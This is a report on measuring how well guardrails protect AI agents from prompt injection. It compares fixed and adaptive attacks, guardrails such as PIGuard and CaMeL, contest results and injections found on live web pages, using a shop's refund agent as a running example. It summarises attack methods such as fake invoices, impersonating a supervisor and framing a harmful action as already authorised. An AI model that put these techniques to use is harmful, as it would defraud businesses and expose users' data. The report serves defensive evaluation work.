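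The budgets were not equal overall, because TrajRed's training used ten candidate attacks for every combination of template and training case, or about 33,500 runs against the agent, while the fixed templates used none. Zhu and Yang also scored each of the six templates alone, although a team with six personas would run them all. Choosing the best template in each suite would give an average of 28.6%, and all six together must do at least that well. TrajRed would also score higher with six tries, so the comparison doesn't show how the full set of templates would do against TrajRed with the same number of tries. Two of the suites had only 14 and 16 test cases but counted as much as the others, which makes the averages noisy.

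Researchers do not agree on how to count training. Ma and colleagues gave two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, the same budget of runs as their own rewriting attack. Both trained attackers did better against nearly every defence when given the longer training schedules their developers had published, but the rewriting attack was still the strongest against eight defences. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the success rates are out of date. Damianakis and Psounis argue for comparing attackers at equal computation. With training included, their attacker used 0.6 seconds of GPU time per try, while the three others they tested used between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds. Testers who pay for model calls might prefer to compare attackers by price.

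### Stored attacks as fixed tests

To measure how often successful attacks still work when rerun as scripts, Jain and colleagues saved every message up to the winning one from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence three times to each of the three defenders. The defender started afresh for each message.

The saved sequences succeeded in 67.2% of 186 trials against the defender they had originally worked on, and in 11.8% of 372 trials against the other two defenders. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only six of 114.

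At a 67.2% success rate, a stored attack often fails by chance. If the shop repairs a fault and replays the attack once, the attack has about a one in three chance of failing even if the repair did nothing. The chance that three replays all fail is about 4%. For an attack that works only 20% of the time, it takes 14 replays to bring that chance below 5%. The shop should measure how often each stored attack works before making the repair, then choose the number of replays. It should also save the whole sequence of messages, because Jain and colleagues' success rates are for full sequences and the successful message alone might work less often.

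Stored attacks are a misleading way to compare models because they transfer poorly. Suppose the shop collects attacks on an agent that runs on Gemini, then switches to GPT-5.4. Most of the attacks would stop working, and the switch would look like a large security improvement even though the attacker had searched only for Gemini's weaknesses. To compare the two models fairly, the shop would need to run a new search against each with the same budget.

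Stored attacks also go out of date as models improve. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own swarm could still make Gemini 4 Argon, one of those recent models, call the wrong tool in a third of scenarios. This shows that old attacks can stop working long before a model resists new ones. The gap between the two rates doesn't measure exactly what the stored attacks miss, because the rates come from different tasks and the swarm attacked the model without its outside safeguards.

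A repair can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the shop adds the false supervisor's exact wording to its text filter, the stored attack will fail every time, but a reworded version may still get the refund. After a repair, the shop should replay the stored attack to check that the old fault has not returned. It should then give an adaptive attacker a new budget for the same goal, to check whether the repair covers more than one wording.

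Old attacks can also help with that search. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a fixed library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the library raised the weaker attacker's success rate within 150 tries from 9% to 27% of scenarios, but the stronger attacker's only from 65% to 66%. But imitating old successes may not be enough. When Zhu and Yang trained a model to copy successful attacks, its success rate fell slightly, from 28.0% to 26.7%.

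## What a passing score hides

Suppose the shop runs 20 persona scripts five times each after its latest repair, and none of the 100 runs ends in a forbidden refund. The guardrails may be strong, but the shop would see the same score if the model ignored these scripts even without guardrails, if the text filter had learned their wording, or if the filter deleted so much text that the agent could do little work of any kind. A weakness that appears in one run in a hundred could also have failed to appear by chance.

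### No successes in 100 runs

The role of luck is easy to calculate. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never working in 100 runs. The highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs is the one that would give such a result only 5% of the time:

*p*(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 clean runs, the limit is 2.95%. Carter and Woolson (2004) give the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For larger tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so the shop would need about 300 clean runs to rule out a 1% attack success rate and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

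A limit of 3% is not very reassuring if attackers can keep trying. By the same formula, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

The shop's 100 runs are also not 100 independent attacks, because five runs of one script share the same lie and the same wording. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible items. If a test has *n* items and runs each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

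variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*V* measures how much the items differ in their true success rates, and *W* measures the randomness between runs of the same item. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more scripts shrink both.

A score of zero makes this easy to overlook. The usual standard error for a success rate *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is zero when *s* is zero, and Miller's version for related items is zero too. The shop has to use the exact limit instead, with an *n* that suits its question:

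| What the shop wants to know | Independent observations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate of these 20 scripts | 100 runs | 3.0% |
| Share of similar scripts that would work, if each one always works or never does | 20 scripts | 13.9% |
| Success rate of one particular script | 5 runs | 45.1% |

Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its output varies, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. An agent that pays out in 10% of runs at its normal setting might never do so at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word.

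These limits don't apply to attacks the shop has not written. Miller assumes that the items are a random sample, but persona authors write what occurs to them, and an attacker looks for what they left out. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the filter PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's standard injection in all 389 cases on GPT-4o-mini. Even if the cases were independent, the upper limit from the formula would be 0.8%. After six rounds of rewriting, the injections succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases.

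### Six rounds of rewriting

For each attacker's goal and each place to plant text, *AutoDojo*, the program that did the rewriting, starts with a scored list of known injections, including the standard template and the output of two earlier automated attacks. Each round then has three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best injections so far with their success counts and guesses what kind of guardrail is active.
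2. It writes one new injection by altering a successful one, combining two, or trying another style. If recent changes have stopped helping, the program makes it switch.
3. The program plants the new text, runs the guarded agent on several user requests that lead it to that text, and counts the successes.

After six rounds, the program returns the best of the new injections. The attacker never sees the agent's replies, the guardrail or the guardrail's scores. The same injection has to work for several users, because someone who posts a false hotel review cannot know who will ask an agent to read it.

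Ma and colleagues tested ten guardrails on five models, using AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The next table covers GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model whose results are now dated, and the newer DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The attack columns give the share of the 389 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, with one final injection per goal and location. The last column gives the share of 57 ordinary tasks that the DeepSeek agent completed without an attack.

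| Guardrail | GPT-4o-mini, template | GPT-4o-mini, rewritten | DeepSeek, template | DeepSeek, rewritten | DeepSeek, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| Reminder (prompt) | 39.3% | 40.4% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
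| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 2.3% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Progent (system-level) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (system-level) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| ROPE (system-level) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 73.7% |

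In several rows, mostly those where the guardrail was weak or absent, the rewritten injections did worse than the template. The template is a blunt command, which works better than the subtler rewritten text on an agent that obeys commands. Ma and colleagues also did not let the program return one of its starting injections, because they wanted to measure what rewriting adds. A real attacker could keep the template where it works better, and would therefore do at least as well as the higher of the two scores.

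Some guardrails look less effective when the attacker is free to choose the attack. On DeepSeek, DataFilter cut the template's success rate by nine tenths, but the minimum success rate for an attacker free to choose fell by only about a third, from 22.6% to 14.7%. The comparison is rough because the actual rates could be higher.

The search's success rate did not depend much on its settings. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve, and 26.2% and 24.9% with two other models as the attacker. Giving the attacker more information, including PIGuard's scores, lowered the rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker rewrote its text until the filter let it through, but the rewriting made the text less effective at directing the agent. These are all single runs without error bars, so differences of a few points mean little, but the rise from zero to 28% is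 too large for that to matter.

### When the model would have refused anyway

The template works in only one of 389 cases (0.3%) on an unguarded Claude Haiku 4.5, so the shop learns almost nothing about PIGuard from its 0.0% score on this model. On GPT-4o-mini, the same score meant the filter had stopped a template that otherwise worked in 228 cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that nobody can meaningfully compare, and PIGuard's two 0.0% scores are a good example.

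A weak attack can even make a guardrail look harmful. With ProtectAI on, the template's success rate on Haiku rose to 2.8%, or 11 cases, ten of them in the Slack suite. The filter may have deleted the sentences that made the planted text look suspicious to the model, or the increase could be a quirk of a single run.

The rewritten injections did little better on Haiku, and never succeeded in more than 1.8% of cases. The model itself resists attacks of this strength, but the test cannot show which guardrails would matter against a stronger attacker.

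The shop can check for this problem by running its scripts with each guardrail switched off. If the scripts rarely work even then, it needs better attacks before it can judge the guardrail. If they often work, it should compare its results with and without the guardrail script by script, as Miller recommends for comparing two models on the same test. This removes the noise from some scripts being harder than others.

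### Filters that learn the wording

In the banking case where the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, PIGuard deletes the template's commands, so the template fails. *AutoDojo*'s version presents the attacker's account as the bill's ordinary payment details. It contains no commands, so PIGuard leaves every sentence in place and the agent pays the attacker. A filter that looks for instructions is unlikely to catch a false invoice. Nasr and colleagues' much longer search had already got past PIGuard in most scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *AutoDojo*'s attacker needed only six rounds and had no information about the filter.

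Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found a related weakness by looking at false alarms. They tested several filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested again.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, with the words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
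| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |

The words triggered more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of PromptGuard 2's, but less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's, so something else in the prompts must have triggered most of LakeraGuard's.

Training a model to resist injections can create similar habits. Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ. The model refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model had probably learned to treat text there as an attack. Llama 3 dates from 2024, but any narrow set of training examples could cause the same mistake.

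Filters can also score well because their developers test them on the same kind of text they trained them on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 105,000 texts from 18 public collections. The classifiers read a language model's internal activations instead of the text itself. In an ordinary test on new texts from the same collections, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996, which is the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on that collection, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

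A classifier can score well partly by recognising which collection a text came from, because some collections contain only attacks and others only harmless text. Between 28% and 44% of the classifiers' most important features depended on particular collections. Dingeto and Leeney's filter showed a milder form of this dependence, catching fewer attacks written by models that had not supplied its training data.

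Format can cause the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on text wrapped in JSON, a format that many tools use for their results, and on text with an official-looking prefix. Such changes mainly caused detectors to flag more harmless text. A team that tunes its filter on one author's personas should therefore test it on another author's, in the format the agent will receive.

### Guardrails that stop the work

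With PIGuard on, the DeepSeek agent completed one of 20 travel tasks, down from 16, because the filter deleted harmless sentences that the agent needed. An attack success rate would not reveal that loss, though the loss might lower the rate and so look like an improvement.

The losses were worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 22 of its 60 tasks without a guardrail, 15 with ROPE, and only one each with ProtectAI and Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL there because it needs detailed policies for each suite. They cite an earlier study in which CaMeL scored zero for attack success on every model and also zero for completed tasks.

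On DeepSeek, the simplest guardrail gave the best trade-off between blocking attacks and completing ordinary tasks. This guardrail, the reminder, is a single sentence before each tool result that tells the agent not to follow instructions in the result. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, and the rewritten injections succeeded in only 5.9% of cases, fewer than with any of the four filters. On GPT-4o-mini they still succeeded in 40.4%. DeepSeek is the newer model and may be better at following the reminder.

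Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, also got good results from instructions in the prompt. They studied agents that work through a computer's command line, and selected tests in which attacks often succeeded. Adding instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while filters designed for chat safety left it at about 44%. However, the instructions made some models worse at their tasks, and the attacks did not adapt to the instructions.

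The shop should therefore report its results for the honest customer who is owed $40 beside those for the thieves.

### Vague requests

An attack's success depends on the user's wording as well as the attacker's. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each one leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as updating an address to one the user provides. Others name the action but leave a detail to a document, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. The vaguest leave the action itself open, such as reading a file and following the instructions in it. The next table gives the rewritten injections' success rates on GPT-4o-mini.

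| Guardrail | Everything stated | Detail left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker only needs to write a plausible document, and nothing in it has to look like an attack. Progent and ROPE were less affected because they restrict actions and where the details of those actions can come from, but vague requests still weakened both. On DeepSeek, attacks on agents guarded by Progent succeeded 20.8% of the time when the request left the action open, compared with 4.6% overall.

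These figures for open actions come from only four user tasks and 24 cases, and the pattern did not appear in AgentDyn's daily-life suite. Still, the shop could easily test for it by running the same poisoned ticket with an open request from an employee, such as "deal with the queue", and then with a specific one, such as a $40 refund on a particular order. A ticket that fails with the specific request might work with the open one.

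### Rules on what the agent may do

The table of ten guardrails suggests that what a passing score means depends on the kind of guardrail. On GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten injections succeeded more than 15% of the time against every filter, but their success rate against the four system-level guardrails never exceeded 9.0% on any of the five models.

In Progent, a language model writes the policy on tool calls and can update it while the agent works. DRIFT has a model plan the calls in advance and check each action against the plan. CaMeL splits the work between two models. One writes a program from the user's request alone and never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text but cannot call tools. Before each call, code checks where the arguments came from. ROPE does the same check, but only for sensitive arguments.

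DRIFT was the most sensitive of the four to rewriting, and its failure rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. It relies partly on a model to judge whether outside text conflicts with the user's task, so wording still matters. The real risk with Progent and DRIFT may also be higher than these rates, because the injections were not fitted to the system they were tested on. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search with a cheaper supporting model inside both guardrails, then switched to GPT-4o for the final test.

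Other evidence is more limited and mixed. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a check modelled on Progent let through one of 20 attacks, and a check modelled on CaMeL let through none. With so few attacks, the 95% intervals for the attack success rates extend up to 23.6% and 16.1%. Nguyen and colleagues adapted both designs to their command-line agents and saw no clear drop in attack success, though they limit that finding to their own adaptations. This may be because these agents do everything through a single tool that runs commands, so rules about tools can't distinguish between actions nearly as easily as they could if refunds and email, for example, had separate tools.

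### An adaptive test of Progent

Developers have mostly tested system-level guardrails with stored attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that confidence in these guardrails may therefore be premature, as it was with filters tested the same way. "Out-of-band" defenses work outside the model. The team belongs to LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

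The protocol gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy and four ways to attack: optimising text against the guardrail, disguising where data came from, tricking the person who approves risky actions, and leaking information through side effects such as error messages. Testers should report the rate of successful attacks, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and the added computation.

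Narisetty and colleagues then carried out a small part of this protocol. They ran Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and every injection task in those suites. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get Progent's model to add it to the policy. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three runs.

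| Suite | No guardrail, template | Progent, template | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the template attacks, but the adaptive result is much weaker evidence. The adaptive attack was one hand-written text that drew on knowledge of Progent's design but did not change in response to failures, so it had little in common with *AutoDojo*'s search. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the template on Slack. The three runs gave similar results, so the result is stable, but they repeated the same cases at temperature zero and don't show that other attacks would fail.

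With Progent's protection, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Part of this difference may be due to the small model, which also wrote Progent's policies, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o to write them.

Narisetty and colleagues did not try optimised text, a stronger agent or any guardrail besides Progent. They also leave open the question of attacks that use only actions the policy already allows, which may be the most important case. The false supervisor's $90 refund is one such attack, because it is within the shop's cap.

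### What the design guarantees and what the policy must get right

Each system-level guardrail combines something that holds whatever the attacker writes with something that a person or a model has to specify correctly.

| Guardrail | What holds by design | What somebody has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund rule | No single refund exceeds the cap | The size of the cap, and a limit on repeated refunds |
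| Progent | Code checks every tool call against the policy | The policy, which a model writes and can widen during the task |
| DRIFT | The plan exists before the agent reads outside text | The plan, and a model's judgment of each departure from it |
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot reach the model that plans the calls | Rules on which sources may supply each argument |
| ROPE | Code blocks a sensitive argument that came from an untrusted source | Which arguments are sensitive and which sources to trust |

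*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, injections succeeded even though CaMeL's two models were still separate. Outside text could not change the program, but it could still supply a false account number for a payment the program was going to make. No attack succeeded with the checks on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The separation itself can also fail if the user's request is vague enough. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could use any of the tools to carry out whatever the file said. Without the policy checks, the attacker had as much control as if there had been only one model.

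CaMeL's few remaining failures in *AutoDojo* were all in the travel suite, and some may not be real failures. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a travel case in which the agent quotes hotel reviews word for word, as the user asked, and the benchmark counts the quotation as a successful attack. A team that sees a low but nonzero attack success rate should read the transcripts before it changes the guardrail.

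A guarantee can also hold for one agent but fail when two agents communicate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one CaMeL agent treats planted text as untrusted but passes it to a second agent as part of a request. The second agent's planning model treats the request as an instruction and sends private information to the attacker. Both agents work as designed, but the record of where the text came from doesn't carry over from the first agent to the second.

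Some rules are hard to write. CaMeL checks its policies at individual tool calls and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out, has no explicit language for rules about a whole run. The shop's cap has the same gap because it checks each refund separately. Narisetty and colleagues add that rules on actions don't stop harmful text, such as a misleading summary that an employee then acts on.

The shop's largest gap is still the chat window, because these designs treat the user as trusted, and here the user is the one posing as a supervisor. To stop that attack, the shop needs a rule that checks the claim itself, for example by refusing any refund when the order record shows that the goods arrived in good condition. Such a rule would work against every persona, scripted or adaptive, as long as the order record is correct.

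## How test attackers compare with real ones

Most guardrails, unlike a rule that checks the order record, stop some attackers better than others, so it matters whether a test's attackers are realistic. Supporters of fixed personas cite attackers who send everybody the same template, while supporters of adaptive testing cite attackers who try again after a refusal, and both kinds exist. Public contests and surveys of live websites give a rough idea of how each kind behaves and show how automated test attackers differ from people.

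### Blind spots of automated attackers

Hofer and colleagues adapted two chatbot attacks to AgentDojo. One, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), needs access to the model's weights. It puts 15 tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it, then swaps tokens over 800 steps to make the agent more likely to reply that it will comply. The other, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), needs only the agent's replies and tool calls. GPT-5 wrote TAP's injections, and GPT-5-mini scored the agent's first response to each from 1 to 10.

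The test covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Each method searched four times with different random seeds, and each resulting injection ran six times. A second version of each method used 18 training combinations to produce one reusable text to wrap around any goal. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
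|---|---|---|
| GCG, written for one task | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, written for many tasks | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, written for one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, written for many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG needs access to a model's weights, and GPT-5's are private, so its GPT-5 results come from injections developed on small open models. In a separate test, Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The single-task injections succeeded in 61.3% of runs on Qwen3-4B, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that develops its attacks on a small free model could therefore get a very good score for its commercial agent and learn almost nothing about the agent's security. The test covered only GCG, and TAP's readable text might transfer better.

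The reusable TAP text is some evidence in favor of fixed attacks, because it did as well as texts written for each task. Against GPT-5, it worked at least once on about twice as many combinations as the tailored texts did. But an adaptive search with a strong attacker model produced it. When GPT-5-mini wrote the reusable text instead, the success rate fell to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and 0.4% on GPT-5. Even the text from the stronger model never worked on GPT-5 in the travel suite, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of training.

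TAP's scoring was also unreliable. The judge flagged every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it flagged on Qwen3-4B were real, and 29.4% of those on GPT-5. The search stops once an injection scores high enough, so it can end with one that doesn't work. A real thief who checked whether the refund had arrived would notice that the injection had failed.

The attacker model also often refused to attack, a problem that Strands Agents checks for. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of searches ended with an empty injection and another 10% with a written refusal instead of an attack. Some injections included a warning to the target that the content was malicious. Hofer and colleagues then presented the task to the attacker as a security assessment and gave low scores to injections that triggered refusals. Empty injections fell to 2%, but written refusals rose to 21%.

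Which attacks worked depended on the target. Commands that claimed authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first try but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 either looked like something the agent expected to read, such as a bill with payment details, or presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. *AutoDojo*'s false invoices and VeriGrey's pretexts worked similarly. A set of personas made up mostly of impostors may therefore be better for testing weaker models than strong ones, although GPT-Red's fake administrator still succeeded on OpenAI's vending machine.

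GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details. This stops an attacker who has planted text in a document and isn't there to answer, but it would not stop a customer in the shop's chat window, who can reply.

### Defences that mislead the attacker

A guardrail can exploit an automated attacker's dependence on its judge. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, studied attackers who send many prompts, let a model pick the apparent successes, and check only a few of those by hand. If a share *η* of the picks are real successes and the attacker checks *K* of them, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of finding at least one:

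1 − (1 − *η*)ᴷ

An ordinary refusal helps this attacker because the judge easily recognises it and discards the attempt. Soosahabi and Namsani propose that a filter that detects an attack should instead return a harmless reply that looks like cooperation. The judge then picks many of these decoys, which lowers *η*.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 messages and the filter catches 300. Of the other 700, ten work, and the judge marks those ten and ten failures as successes. An attacker who checks five of these 20 has about a 97% chance of finding a working attack. If the filter instead answers the 300 caught messages with decoys, and the judge marks 240 of those as successes too, only ten of the 260 marked messages work and the chance falls to about 18%.

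In tests against three automated attack programs, the decoys nearly eliminated confirmed successes, and some programs stopped early because they counted a decoy as a success. However, the programs were trying to get harmful text from a model, and the analysis excludes attackers who can easily check every attempt. A refund thief can do so by seeing whether the money arrives.

Decoys would therefore do little to protect the shop's refunds, but they could make its tests unreliable. An automated attacker guided by a text judge would pursue the decoys and find few real failures, so the guardrail would look strong. The tester can avoid this by using the ledger to tell the attacker whether each attempt succeeded. Honest customers whom the filter flags by mistake would also get the misleading replies.

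### What people do in contests

Human attackers don't need a judge model, and several contests have recorded what large numbers of them try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early public contest in attacking agents. Participants caused widespread violations of the agents' policies, and their attacks were used to build a benchmark.

Hofer and colleagues compare their results with those of a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered office tools, coding and computer use. In most of them, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

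The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found a working attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the contest ended, so the contestants had not run out of working attacks.

These contestants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the whole conversation before the injection point and knew which tool call they had to cause. They could also watch the agent respond before deciding whether to submit an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That bound does not cover a customer who argues with the agent over several turns, because the contest did not allow multi-turn attacks. Prizes can also give contestants goals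 that a thief would not share, such as writing short prompts, which Nasr and colleagues rewarded.

Some contestants reused templates heavily, even though they were free to adapt. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The template included a fake control panel and a claim that the agent was inside a simulation. Dehghantanha left LLMail-Inject, another contest with adaptive attackers, out of a count of attack types because its many near-duplicates would have dominated the count.

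This suggests that adapting and repeating are often two stages of the same attack. A person experiments until something works, then sends it to many targets. A fixed test can represent the second stage well if it contains templates already known to work, but it cannot represent the search for new ones.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jain and colleagues' smaller replay test showed a similar asymmetry.

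A team choosing stored attacks should therefore prefer ones that succeeded against the most resistant model available. Contestants could reuse a successful attack on other models, so these transfer rates may be somewhat too high.

Contests also go out of date, so the organisers have repeated this one, several times up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's developer is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty on agents in software that companies use, which should be closer to real conditions.

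### Disclosed flaws and attacks on live websites

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, is a well-known example of an injection against a commercial product. A paper cited in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of this kind, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. Such a case proves that an attack is possible outside a benchmark. It is weaker evidence of what criminals usually do, because security researchers look for new and serious flaws, and criminals can use old ones.

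Surveys give a better picture of ordinary attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The next table sorts the injections by apparent purpose, and some may have more than one.

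| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Identify visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these authors are site owners who object to automated visitors, and few resemble the thief the shop worries about. However, the rare attempts to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, as did 157 attempts to make an agent run a command.

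The people who wrote the injections mostly reused known text. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, a command to drop the current task and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Some of this repetition comes from single sites that put the same text on every page. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host. But another appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so reuse across hosts is also common, though one company may run many of those hosts. The text also changes slowly. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already had an injection then.

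These injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 1.1% or fewer on the other formats. Some of the low rates are misleading, because long pages often exceeded a model's input limit and produced an error. It is also much easier to corrupt a summary than a refund, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that need a tool call.

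Google searched several monthly snapshots of the public web and also found little sophistication. It saw pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of attempts it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

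### Observed attacks, replayed and adapted

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections from pages that a commercial browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models voted twice each on about 1.1 million pages and confirmed injections on 58,036 of them. After further checks, 32,187 went into a benchmark with their wording unchanged. In about a quarter of the benchmark cases, the injection and the page shared no language, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not. This is more likely if the injections were copied from elsewhere than if they were tailored to the page.

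Chen and colleagues then tested 1,024 tasks on seven agents. They sent each injection once as they had found it. If it failed, an attacker model rewrote it using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table covers four of the agents and gives the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Agent's model | Original text, one try | Adapted, up to 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
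| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

The first column supports the case for fixed tests, because it measures how a large sample of real injections would affect these agents if left unchanged. The second column shows how much worse the effects could be if the attackers started adapting their injections.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting from that of retrying, but the formula for independent attempts gives an upper limit on what retrying alone could do. If one try breaks an average of 0.49% of tasks on GPT-5.5, 64 tries with the same text would be expected to break at most about 27%. The adaptive attacker broke 65%, so rewriting must have helped. On Sonnet 5, the limit is about 73% and the attacker broke 31%, so retries alone could explain that result.

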